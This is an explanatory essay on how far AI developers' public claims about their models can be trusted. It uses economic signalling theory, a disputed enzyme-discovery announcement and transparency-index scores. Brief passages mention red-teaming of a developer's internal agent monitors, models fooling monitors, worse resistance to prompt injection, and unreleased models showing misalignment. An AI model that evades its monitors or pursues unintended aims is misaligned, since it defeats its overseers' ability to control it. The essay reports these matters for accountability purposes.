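# The credibility of AI developers' public accounts of their systems, and how third parties can verify them

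## What AI developers publish about their systems and what kinds of claims it contains

AI developers are companies that train and release AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. They publish their models' test results, the steps they took to make the models safe, and problems that arose after release. Customers, insurers, legislators and researchers rely on these accounts because the companies hold most of the relevant information. But the companies also sell the models, and favourable accounts help sales. A third party is anyone outside the developer who checks its claims, such as an auditing firm, a university group, a regulator or a campaign organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

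### The main documents

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran, the limits they found and the safeguards they added. Anthropic's 2026 publications on its Mythos model show how broad such reporting can be. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites their detailed results on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), as well as their reports of a large jump in the model's ability at cyberattack and defence, an average fourfold gain in staff productivity, and wide internal use by staff late in the model's development.

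In a safety framework, a developer commits in advance to testing for specific dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and to taking specific precautions if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish such a framework. The law also requires them to assess catastrophic risks from the models they use internally and to submit quarterly summaries, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what those summaries should contain.

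OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models set out how each company wants its models to act, for instance when a user asks for something harmful or when two instructions conflict. Anthropic also uses its constitution in training. Both documents are statements of intent, so readers need other evidence to tell whether the models behave as intended.

Developers also publish interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model while it works. For example, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a September 2026 biology paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, all Anthropic staff, attributes Claude Mythos 5's ability to spot repeated stretches of DNA to particular internal signals.

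The last category is incident reports, in which a company tells the public or an affected party about something its models did that it had not intended. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI notified the government of New South Wales that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) had accessed a state website. The news site Bot Mutiny noted beneath its article *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) that this was the sixth Australian government site to receive such a notice. OpenAI was then searching for further cases in 50 petabytes of its own records, which nobody else had, at a stated cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

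### Four kinds of claim

Any one of these documents can contain claims that need quite different evidence. It helps to sort the claims by subject: what the model can do, how it behaves, how the company made it, and what the company does internally.

Claims about what a model can do are the easiest for outsiders to test. If a company reports that its model solves 80 per cent of a set of programming tasks, anyone with an account can run the same tasks, and a much lower score under the same conditions would count against the claim. However, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which graded thirteen developers on how much they disclose, found that companies test their flagship models extensively but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with its training data,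 and a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve similar problems. Part of the evidence for a capability claim is therefore in training records that only the developer can see.

Claims that a model cannot do something dangerous are easier to refute than to confirm. An outsider can refute one by getting the model to do it once, but even many failed attempts do not rule out that a more skilled person would have succeeded. Outsiders cannot try at all if the company has not released the model.

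A single transcript can refute a developer's claim that its model never behaves in a certain way, and users can produce transcripts. But a careful company will claim only that a fault is rare, and a rate across millions of conversations can come only from the developer's logs, which users reasonably expect it to keep private. Developers usually publish test results instead. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether the result carries over to ordinary use, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. If a model breaks these rules, its training fell short of the company's aim, but the company may still have described that aim accurately.

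Claims about how the company made the model, including the training data, the computing power and the people whose labour went into the data, are even harder to check. The evidence against a false claim would be the datasets, the records of which data went into which training run, and the logs and invoices for computing. The developer holds nearly all of this, though cloud providers and firms that license data to it may hold fragments. A finished model gives its users only partial clues to what went into it. Wan and colleagues list training data and training compute among the topics on which companies are most opaque.

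A company's internal practices include which models its staff use, for what, under what monitoring and with whose approval. Charnock and colleagues turn this into questions with definite answers, such as what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, whether models run without human steering for seconds or for days, and whether the company has tried to get its models to fool its own monitors. The review logs, access records and staff that could contradict a false answer are all inside the company. An outsider with access can learn a lot. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

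### The enzyme announcement

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching a database of genetic sequences. The announcement and the dispute that followed mixed three separate claims: that the system exists and is new, that the agents found it largely alone, and that Anthropic had not trained Claude on its users' conversations.

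The system was found in the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene next to it, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The row resembles one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that each row holds 3 to 21 copies of the repeat. In published data from one phage, RNA copied from the row made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Biologists elsewhere can examine the sequences and the infection data. The system's function is still unknown, and Yoon and colleagues have not shown that the enzyme is active.

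The claim of novelty is harder to assess. According to Bot Mutiny, Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Sequence data cannot settle that objection, because it concerns what counts as a discovery.

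Readers cannot tell from the sequences how far the agents worked alone, because that claim is about the process. By Constantin's account, Anthropic's team gave Claude a single research brief. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input and produced 19 reports for people to read. The find came from a detour from the main search. While inspecting the sequence next to an odd-looking enzyme, one agent noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". It then counted the copies and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

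Bot Mutiny compared Anthropic's descriptions of how much humans contributed, and they are not quite consistent. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, credited the discovery "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. According to the technical report, the search ran without human intervention, but in the later phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The technical report and Amodei's remark are broadly consistent. The announcement is harder to reconcile with them, since directing an analysis is neither a prompt nor laboratory work, unless Anthropic meant that sentence to cover only the search.

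Yoon and colleagues support their account with session transcripts, which log what each agent read, ran and wrote. To test the account, a third party would need the complete transcripts, the exact wording of the brief, and a record of any earlier searches that failed or that staff adjusted before trying again. The record of earlier searches matters most, because the log of one successful run gives little indication of how much human guidance went into reaching it. Anthropic would presumably hold all three. In Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin observed that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems do well at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". His comment is a good reason to want the logs, but weak evidence that the account is wrong.

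The third statement came in reply to Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre told The New York Times that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. The Irish Times reprinted the story as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published its findings. It regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. According to Bot Mutiny's quotation of the interview, Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. The company answered that it knew of no previously published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular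 biology team has no access to those transcripts.

In October, Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own. He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that much more prior knowledge and human direction went into the search than the word "autonomous" implies. Recul reported that Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

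The public can check only one part of Anthropic's reply. Any biologist can search the literature for an earlier description of ART, but finding none would not answer Mestre, because his work is unpublished. He could produce dated drafts and his conversations with Claude to show what his team knew, when they knew it, and what they typed in. Establishing what happened to that text afterwards would require examining the records of Mythos 5's training data and the logs of who opened stored conversations, and Anthropic holds both. Even if the training records contained none of his team's text, that would not settle his other suspicion, because scientists can steer a search heavily without any user's transcript entering the training data.

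### Secrecy, audits and access

To settle the argument by publishing its training records, Anthropic would have to disclose the whole dataset, because that is the only way to prove that something is absent from it. A developer's training data is among its most valuable trade secrets. The access logs concern other people's private conversations, and a research group with unpublished drafts in its account would be unlikely to want them made public to settle a dispute about someone else's.

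Charnock and colleagues describe similar worries about disclosing how companies use models internally. Figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy to competitors, or alert them to a new model long before release. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a model with bad aims, get round them. They also name a less respectable motive, which is to avoid the criticism or regulatory attention that could follow from admitting that models work with little human oversight. A reader who finds a gap in a system card cannot tell which of these motives produced it. A reassuring sentence in the same place doesn't help much either if the company would have written it whether or not it was true.

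The usual solution is to show the evidence to a few people instead of everyone. In an audit, a third party checks a developer's claims or practices against evidence, including evidence the public cannot see. Brundage and colleagues want such audits to become routine for the most capable systems. They point out that companies already open sensitive files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar approach to reporting on developers' internal use of their systems, with short summaries for the public and the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties.

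How much an auditor can establish depends on their access. People in the field distinguish three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, the auditor can send the model inputs and see only its outputs, much as an ordinary user does. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what it does) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input).

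These levels cover only access to a model, not to the company's papers, logs and staff, which an auditor may need just as much. Someone with white-box access to Mythos 5 could check Yoon and colleagues' finding about internal signals that respond to repeated DNA, but would still need Anthropic's data records to settle whether Mestre's conversations were in the training set.

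## When a company's statement counts as evidence

Mestre cannot open Anthropic's training records. For now he has only the company's word that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and he has to decide how much that should change his mind. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, implies that a statement is informative only if a company for which it is true is more likely to make it than a company for which it is false.

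Suppose that 100 of 200 developers have safeguards that work, and an outsider can't tell which, so the outsider gives each developer a 50 per cent chance. All 100 write "our safeguards work" in their system cards, and so do 90 of the others. The claim is true for 100 of the 190 developers that make it, so reading it should raise the outsider's estimate to about 53 per cent. If an auditor tests the safeguards, and 95 of the developers with working safeguards pass but only 20 of the others do, then 95 of the 115 that pass have safeguards that work. A pass should therefore raise the estimate to about 83 per cent.

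The outsider multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 1.1 for the bare statement (100 to 90) and 4.75 for the audit (95 to 20). The result also depends on the starting point, so a sceptic who began at 10 per cent would reach only 11 per cent after reading the statement and about 35 per cent after the audit.

A statement that a company would make whether or not it was true is a reputational display. The claim in the example is close to being one, though omitting it would show that a developer is unsound, because only unsound developers in the example omit it. Nobody knows the real percentages for AI developers. The useful question is how many of them would make the claim if it were false, and what would stop the rest from making it.

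### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it proves false. Such talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer with two vacancies, one suited to an able person and the other to a less able one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can take her word. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing.

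Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed what happens when the interests of speaker and listener partly overlap. Suppose the quality of safeguards runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each developer wants customers to think its safeguards are 10 points better than they are. It does not want them to overestimate by more, because they would then use the model for work it cannot safely do. Exact figures would be useless here, because if customers subtracted 10 points from every claim, developers would add 20 to leave customers with an estimate 10 points too high.

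Vaguer claims can still be credible. Suppose developers below 30 call their safeguards "basic" and those above 30 call them "strong". Customers take the words to mean 15 and 65, the averages of the two groups. A developer at 20 would like customers to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it says "basic". If developers wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even these two words would stop being informative, because every developer would say "strong". Sobel and Crawford proved that, under standard assumptions, communication in equilibrium always takes this form, with the speaker revealing only a range. They also showed that, in one sense, communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences converge.

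A developer can therefore be credible on one subject but not on another. A warning that a model makes mistakes in medical dosages protects customers from harm and the company from their anger. But every developer wants regulators to think that its model is safe and that it followed its own rules, just as Sally wants the better-paid job. Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring all cheap talk is always logically consistent, but they don't recommend it. People normally start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin also note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.

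Most corporate statements fall somewhere between those a company can falsify without consequence and those it cannot falsify at all, a scale described in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008). Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give two examples from company reporting. Outsiders can partly verify an 8-K, the form on which US companies announce major events, so lying in one is risky. Misleading investors in an earnings forecast is less risky because a legal safe harbour gives managers some protection. An AI developer's benchmark score for a released model is more like the 8-K, while its promise about how it will handle its next model is more like the forecast.

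In Kartik's model, nearly everyone exaggerates, even though exaggerating has a downside for them. Readers expect it and discount what they read, so a company that told the truth would look worse than it was. Readers can still tell roughly how good low-quality companies are from their claims, but companies near the top all make the strongest claims available. By that logic, "our safest model yet" may be accurate and still tell readers little, because a company with somewhat worse results would have used the same phrase.

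A company's admissions of weakness deserve more weight than its reassurances, because a company whose model had improved would have no reason to report a decline. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* draws attention to two such admissions. Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections (malicious text that changes what a model has been told to do), and the model had become worse at handling self-harm risks. The CAISS researchers complain that Anthropic reported both declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and they found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Their complaint seems fair, but they could make it only because the card contained the results.

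### Costly signals

When interests conflict, a company can try to prove its quality by doing something expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when this works. In its example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Schooling does not make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones only a half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

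The less able stay away from school if 2 − *y* is less than 1, and the more able enrol if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any requirement *y* between 1 and 2 units, and the employer can then infer ability from the diploma. More generally, the benefit of being believed must be more than the signal costs a sound firm and less than it costs an unsound one.

However large the cost of an action, it helps distinguish careful developers from careless ones only if it differs between them. Suppose a reputation for good safeguards would bring a developer $30 million in sales. A $20 million donation to safety research would cost both kinds of developer the same, and both would profit from making it, so the donation doesn't show which kind a developer is. Inviting outside experts to attack its safeguards and publish whatever they find might cost a careful developer $5 million in staff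 time and a careless one $60 million in lost contracts, so only the careful developer would gain from doing it.

Spence's employer also learns from experience, and stops paying extra for diplomas if graduates turn out to be no better than anyone else. The public seldom gets to correct its beliefs about AI safeguards this way, because serious failures may be rare and the developer often holds the records of lesser ones. A worthless signal can therefore remain trusted for years. Even a signal that works can be wasteful. With equal numbers of both kinds of applicant and no schooling, everyone in the example would earn 1.5, whereas in the signalling equilibrium the less able earn 1 and the more able earn less than 1.5 after paying for school. Outsiders should therefore prefer a cheap test to an expensive signal if both distinguish sound developers from unsound ones equally well.

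### Four types of cost, and three decisions to hold back

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this thinking to AI. It defines a costly signal slightly differently from Spence, as a statement or action for which the sender will lose something if it backs down, and distinguishes four types.

A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It incurs sunk costs when it pays upfront, for instance to build test facilities. Installment costs come later, as when a company submits to continuing verification of its systems. Reducible costs come upfront, but the company can recover them over time depending on what it does next. One of CSET's examples is investing in interpretable models.

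Spence's condition gives reason to trust some of these signals more than others. A rich company with poor safeguards can build a test facility as easily as a company with good ones. Repeated verification is more promising, because each inspection is another chance to find problems, and only a company that is hiding some has much to fear from it. Reducible costs also favour sincere companies if a company recovers its money only by doing what it promised.

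A public commitment constrains a company only to the extent that breaking it would hurt the company. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* records that Anthropic changed a central commitment of its safety policy in 2026. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She had long thought the policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms. Whether or not she is right about Anthropic's motives, a pledge is a weak constraint on a company that would face only some bad press for changing it and has much more at stake.

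*Decoding Intentions* gives Anthropic's delayed release of its Claude chatbot as an example of a costly signal. Anthropic held Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report classes the lost revenue as an installment cost and concludes that it made the company's commitment to safety more credible. The report considers OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 a less effective signal. Researchers welcomed the card, but in the report's judgement, the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it by pushing competitors to rush their own products through safety review.

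Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time. According to Fortune (2024), she resigned in late 2023 after helping to oust its chief executive, Sam Altman. A director has reason to be lenient toward her own company, though one in conflict with its chief executive may have reason to be harsh.

Amodei has said that the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight. The strength of the signal depends on what Anthropic expected to lose when it made the decision, before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

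Even a large expected loss from delaying Claude's release would not have shown that the model was safe. Forgone sales depend on the product's quality and how many customers the company could serve, and a model with bad safeguards might have sold just as well. The delay is better evidence about motives. Managers who worried about starting a race would have accepted the loss more readily than managers who did not, so an outsider could reasonably think somewhat better of Anthropic's priorities at the time, but would learn very little about the model.

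A later case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company gave anything up by holding back a model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports the company's explanation that the model's cyber capabilities made a broad release irresponsible. The same day, Pouladian (2026) argued in *The Compute Confession* that the real constraint was hardware, and that Anthropic lacked enough of it to run the model widely. This was one outside analyst's opinion, and both explanations could be true. But if he was right, a company with no worries about misuse would also have restricted the model, so the restriction is weak evidence of Anthropic's caution.

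In August 2026 the two companies' positions seemed to reverse. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some model work and slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that the safeguards described in a 186-page report meant it did not need to pause work on its most capable models.

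Toner called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, and it probably was one, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and a delay at that moment is expensive. But Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, who considered the effort legitimate, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. A company that cared only about keeping its staff might therefore have paused too. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that contained the threshold. The pause was hardly reassuring about the models themselves, since Altman said at the time that unreleased ones showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably pursue the aims their makers intended.

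Anthropic gave up nothing by making its statement. The statement may still be true, since a company whose safeguards are good enough has no reason to pause, and trusting only companies that pause would penalise it for being well prepared. The statement's credibility depends on whether outsiders can test the safeguards that the 186 pages describe. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) observes that AI policy proposals often amount to demands for particular signals. It is more useful to demand tests that a badly prepared company would fail than sacrifices that any company could make.

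### What silence tells an outsider

A company may also say nothing. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can withhold information but cannot lie, perhaps because buyers can verify whatever a seller shows them. They concluded that buyers should assume the worst about what a silent seller is withholding.

Suppose again that quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and that disclosure is free. If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 50, so developers above 50 would publish their results. The average of those still silent would then fall to 25, so developers above 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the very worst had nothing to gain by publishing.

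If a developer loses something by disclosing its results, it will stay silent when its quality is below a certain level. Suppose the loss is equal to 10 points of quality. A developer at 20 is left with 10 if it publishes. If it stays silent, outsiders assume its quality is 10, the average of everyone below 20. It does equally well either way, and every developer below it does better by staying silent. The cut-off is always twice the loss, so if the loss were 30 points, every developer below 60 would stay silent. For AI companies, the loss includes the trade secrets and security details described earlier. The more a company would really lose by publishing, the less its silence should count against it, and the more easily a company with bad results can use the same excuse.

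Unravelling also stops early if some companies have no evidence to show. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, analysed this case in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free but half of the developers never ran the relevant test, whatever their quality. Among 200 developers, 100 are silent because they have no results, and their average quality is 50. Of the 100 that have results, about 41 hide them, and their average quality is about 21. The silent group as a whole then averages about 41, so any developer with results below 41 looks better by staying silent, and those with the worst results gain the most.

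If only a tenth of developers had no results, the cut-off would fall to about 24. A law that requires companies to run a test therefore makes their silence stronger evidence of a bad result, even if they can keep the results private. SB 53 may have some of this effect, since the largest developers can no longer easily claim they never assessed catastrophic risks from internal use.

All of this assumes that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a laboratory game. One player knew a number and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Players tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, as the theory predicts. But many guessers were not sceptical enough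 about withheld numbers unless they received repeated feedback on how they had done. The players who withheld numbers had accurate beliefs, on average, about how guessers would respond, and they withheld more when they expected higher guesses.

An insurer or regulator reading a system card is in a different situation from someone playing a laboratory game for small stakes, and professionals may be harder to fool. But they don't necessarily get the feedback that helped the players. If a developer leaves a test result out of a system card, readers may never learn what it was.

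### When a false claim does not pay

Companies can lie, although the silence argument depends on their being unable to, and the prospect of being caught holds them back. A company can expect to lose money on a false claim when the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the gain. If a false safety claim would bring in $50 million and the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the loss has to be more than $500 million to deter it. If the chance of exposure rises to 50 per cent, a loss of just over $100 million is enough.

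Kartik gives random tax audits as an example of how this makes lying costly. A company's loss can include fines, lawsuits, cancelled contracts and damage to its reputation. Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but AI developers release several models a year, and one exposed falsehood could lead people to doubt their later true statements. Delay weakens the deterrent. If exposure would come only after five years and the company discounts future losses at 10 per cent a year, the $500 million threshold rises to about $805 million.

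The rule also explains why vague claims deserve little weight. Hardly any discovery could prove that a company does not "take safety seriously". If the chance of exposure is one in a thousand, the loss from exposure would have to exceed $50 billion to deter the same lie, which gains the company $50 million. Critics could more easily disprove a specific claim, such as a model's refusal rate on a named set of requests.

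In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 unsound developers claimed that their safeguards worked. If the threat of exposure cut that number to 30, the same claim in a system card would raise an outsider's belief in it from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent, nearly as much as the audit did. However, deterrence does not affect a company that sincerely but wrongly believes its safeguards work. Such a company will accept any penalty clause, and only a test of the safeguards will find the error.

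By 2020, governments and companies had published many statements of AI principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged developers to move on to verifiable claims, for which others could hold them accountable. It proposed ways to make claims easier to check, including outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, better records of how developers build their systems, and secure hardware. In the terms used here, each of these turns a reputational display into a checkable disclosure, which is a statement specific enough, and backed by enough access, for someone else to discover if it is false.

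Miles Brundage, the lead author, later wrote in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that before outsiders could trust a developer, they would need high confidence that it will not cause or enable a catastrophe by accident, that its statements about risks and about how people use its technology are complete and accurate, and that it is not planning deliberate harm. Completeness is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because a system card can leave out the worst result even if every sentence in it is true. Brundage thinks earning such trust is difficult because companies have reasons for secrecy and because the same general-purpose system can serve both harmless and harmful ends.

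Brundage suggests paying people who report false claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. One of his examples is a laboratory that deceives its auditors about which model they are testing. An outside test might never detect that, but several employees would probably know. A reward makes one of them more likely to report it, so false claims are more likely to be exposed even when outsiders cannot check them. Brundage also warns that a badly designed scheme could encourage people to leak sensitive technology, or even to cause the misconduct they then report.

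The table rates common kinds of disclosure on these tests. The ratings are rough and assume no special legal penalty, though fines vary by jurisdiction.

| Disclosure | Cost to the company if it is false | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| General assurance, such as "our safeguards are robust" | Almost none, because little could disprove it | No |
| Published rules for how a model should behave | Low; the company can call a breach a training failure | They can test the behaviour, but not what the company intended |
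| Pledge to pause if a model reaches a danger threshold | Moderate, and lower if the company can rewrite the pledge | They can read the pledge, but the test results are mostly internal |
| Delayed or restricted release, with safety given as the reason | The company loses the same revenue whether or not the reason is true | They can see the delay, but not the reason for it |
| Benchmark score for a released model, with full test conditions | Moderate: embarrassment and lost customers | Yes, by repeating the test, though overlap with training data may stay hidden |
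| Admission that a safeguard has got worse | Low, but the company has little reason to invent it | Often, if the model is available |
| Statement about what was in the training data | Potentially high, but exposure is unlikely | Rarely, without the company's records |
| Account of how staff use and monitor models internally | Potentially high if an employee or auditor contradicts it | Only with access to logs and staff |
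| Claim that an independent auditor has tested and may report on freely | High, because the auditor can publish a contradiction | Yes, within the limits of the auditor's access |

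## Indices and trackers that score what companies disclose

A reader who wants to treat a company's silence as a warning first has to notice it, which is hard in a system card of 200 pages. Several research groups do this work for everyone else. They draw up a list of things a developer could disclose, search its publications for each one, and publish a score. One of the few that compare companies over several years is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) with researchers from other universities. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build chatbots and other products.)

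### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index produces a score

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how the company distributes it and how people use it. Each indicator has a definition and notes on what would satisfy it. To earn the point for licensed data, for example, a company has to name the five largest sources of licensed material in its training data.

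For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, the researchers searched the internet for what ten companies had already published. For the second, they asked 19 companies to write a report covering every indicator, and 14 did so (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, 2024). In 2025, Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies and only seven wrote reports, a fall in participation from 74 to 30 per cent (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

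The 2025 team itself wrote reports for six more companies that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. It searched for information by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the people had missed for 13 indicators per company, and the people found information that the agent had missed for eight. A company can therefore lose a point for something it has disclosed because nobody found it. The other ten companies stayed out of the index. One told the team it was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses.

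Two team members then independently score every company on every indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company receives its draft scores with the reasons for them, and can contest them or disclose more. In 2025 companies clarified or added information on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points between draft and publication, with AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gaining 19 points.

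Scores depend partly on how much effort a company puts into the process. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that declined to averaged 25. Some of that gap arises because only the company knows certain facts, such as how it organises its staff. But the companies that declined also seem to be more secretive. Six indicators require a company to release something publicly, such as the model's weights or a log of changes. The companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of those six on average, and the others met 3.5.

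Approaching companies directly also brings out new information. In 2024, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, raising the average score by 14.2 points. Writer, an American company that sells models to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. OpenAI's only addition was a statement implying that it could not detect text written by GPT-4.

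### Why the average fell in 2025

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.7 in December 2025. Wan and colleagues give the last figure as 40 in their summary. The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. The team changed both the companies and the questions after the 2024 edition, so the 17-point fall in the average is not clear evidence that companies in general became more secretive.

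Nine companies appear in both editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
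| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Average of the nine | 55 | 49 | −6 | |

The average for these nine fell by only about 6 points, so most of the 17-point drop comes from changes in which companies were scored. DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney entered with low scores. The top scorer in 2024, a collaboration between BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow with 85 points, was no longer on the list.

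The indicators changed even more than the companies did. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and the team had rewritten, split or merged the other 36. Many became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a very general description of what its model could do, but the new version required it to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the last stage of development. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points, and the totals do not show how much of the 6-point fall came from the changes to the indicators.

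However, some companies disclosed less than before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs said it trained its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but gave no figure for its new one. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and lost points in all three parts of the index.

Mistral's drop in score is harder to interpret. In 2024 the scorers assessed Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 they assessed Medium 3, whose weights Mistral did not release, and the scorers had to write the report themselves. The company lost all 15 of its points for data, labour and computing. Its decision to sell a closed model, less interest in the index and greater secrecy could each have contributed.

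### Scoring promises

Similar methods can show whether companies keep their promises, or at least whether they publish evidence of doing so. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights from theft and labeling AI-made images and sound.

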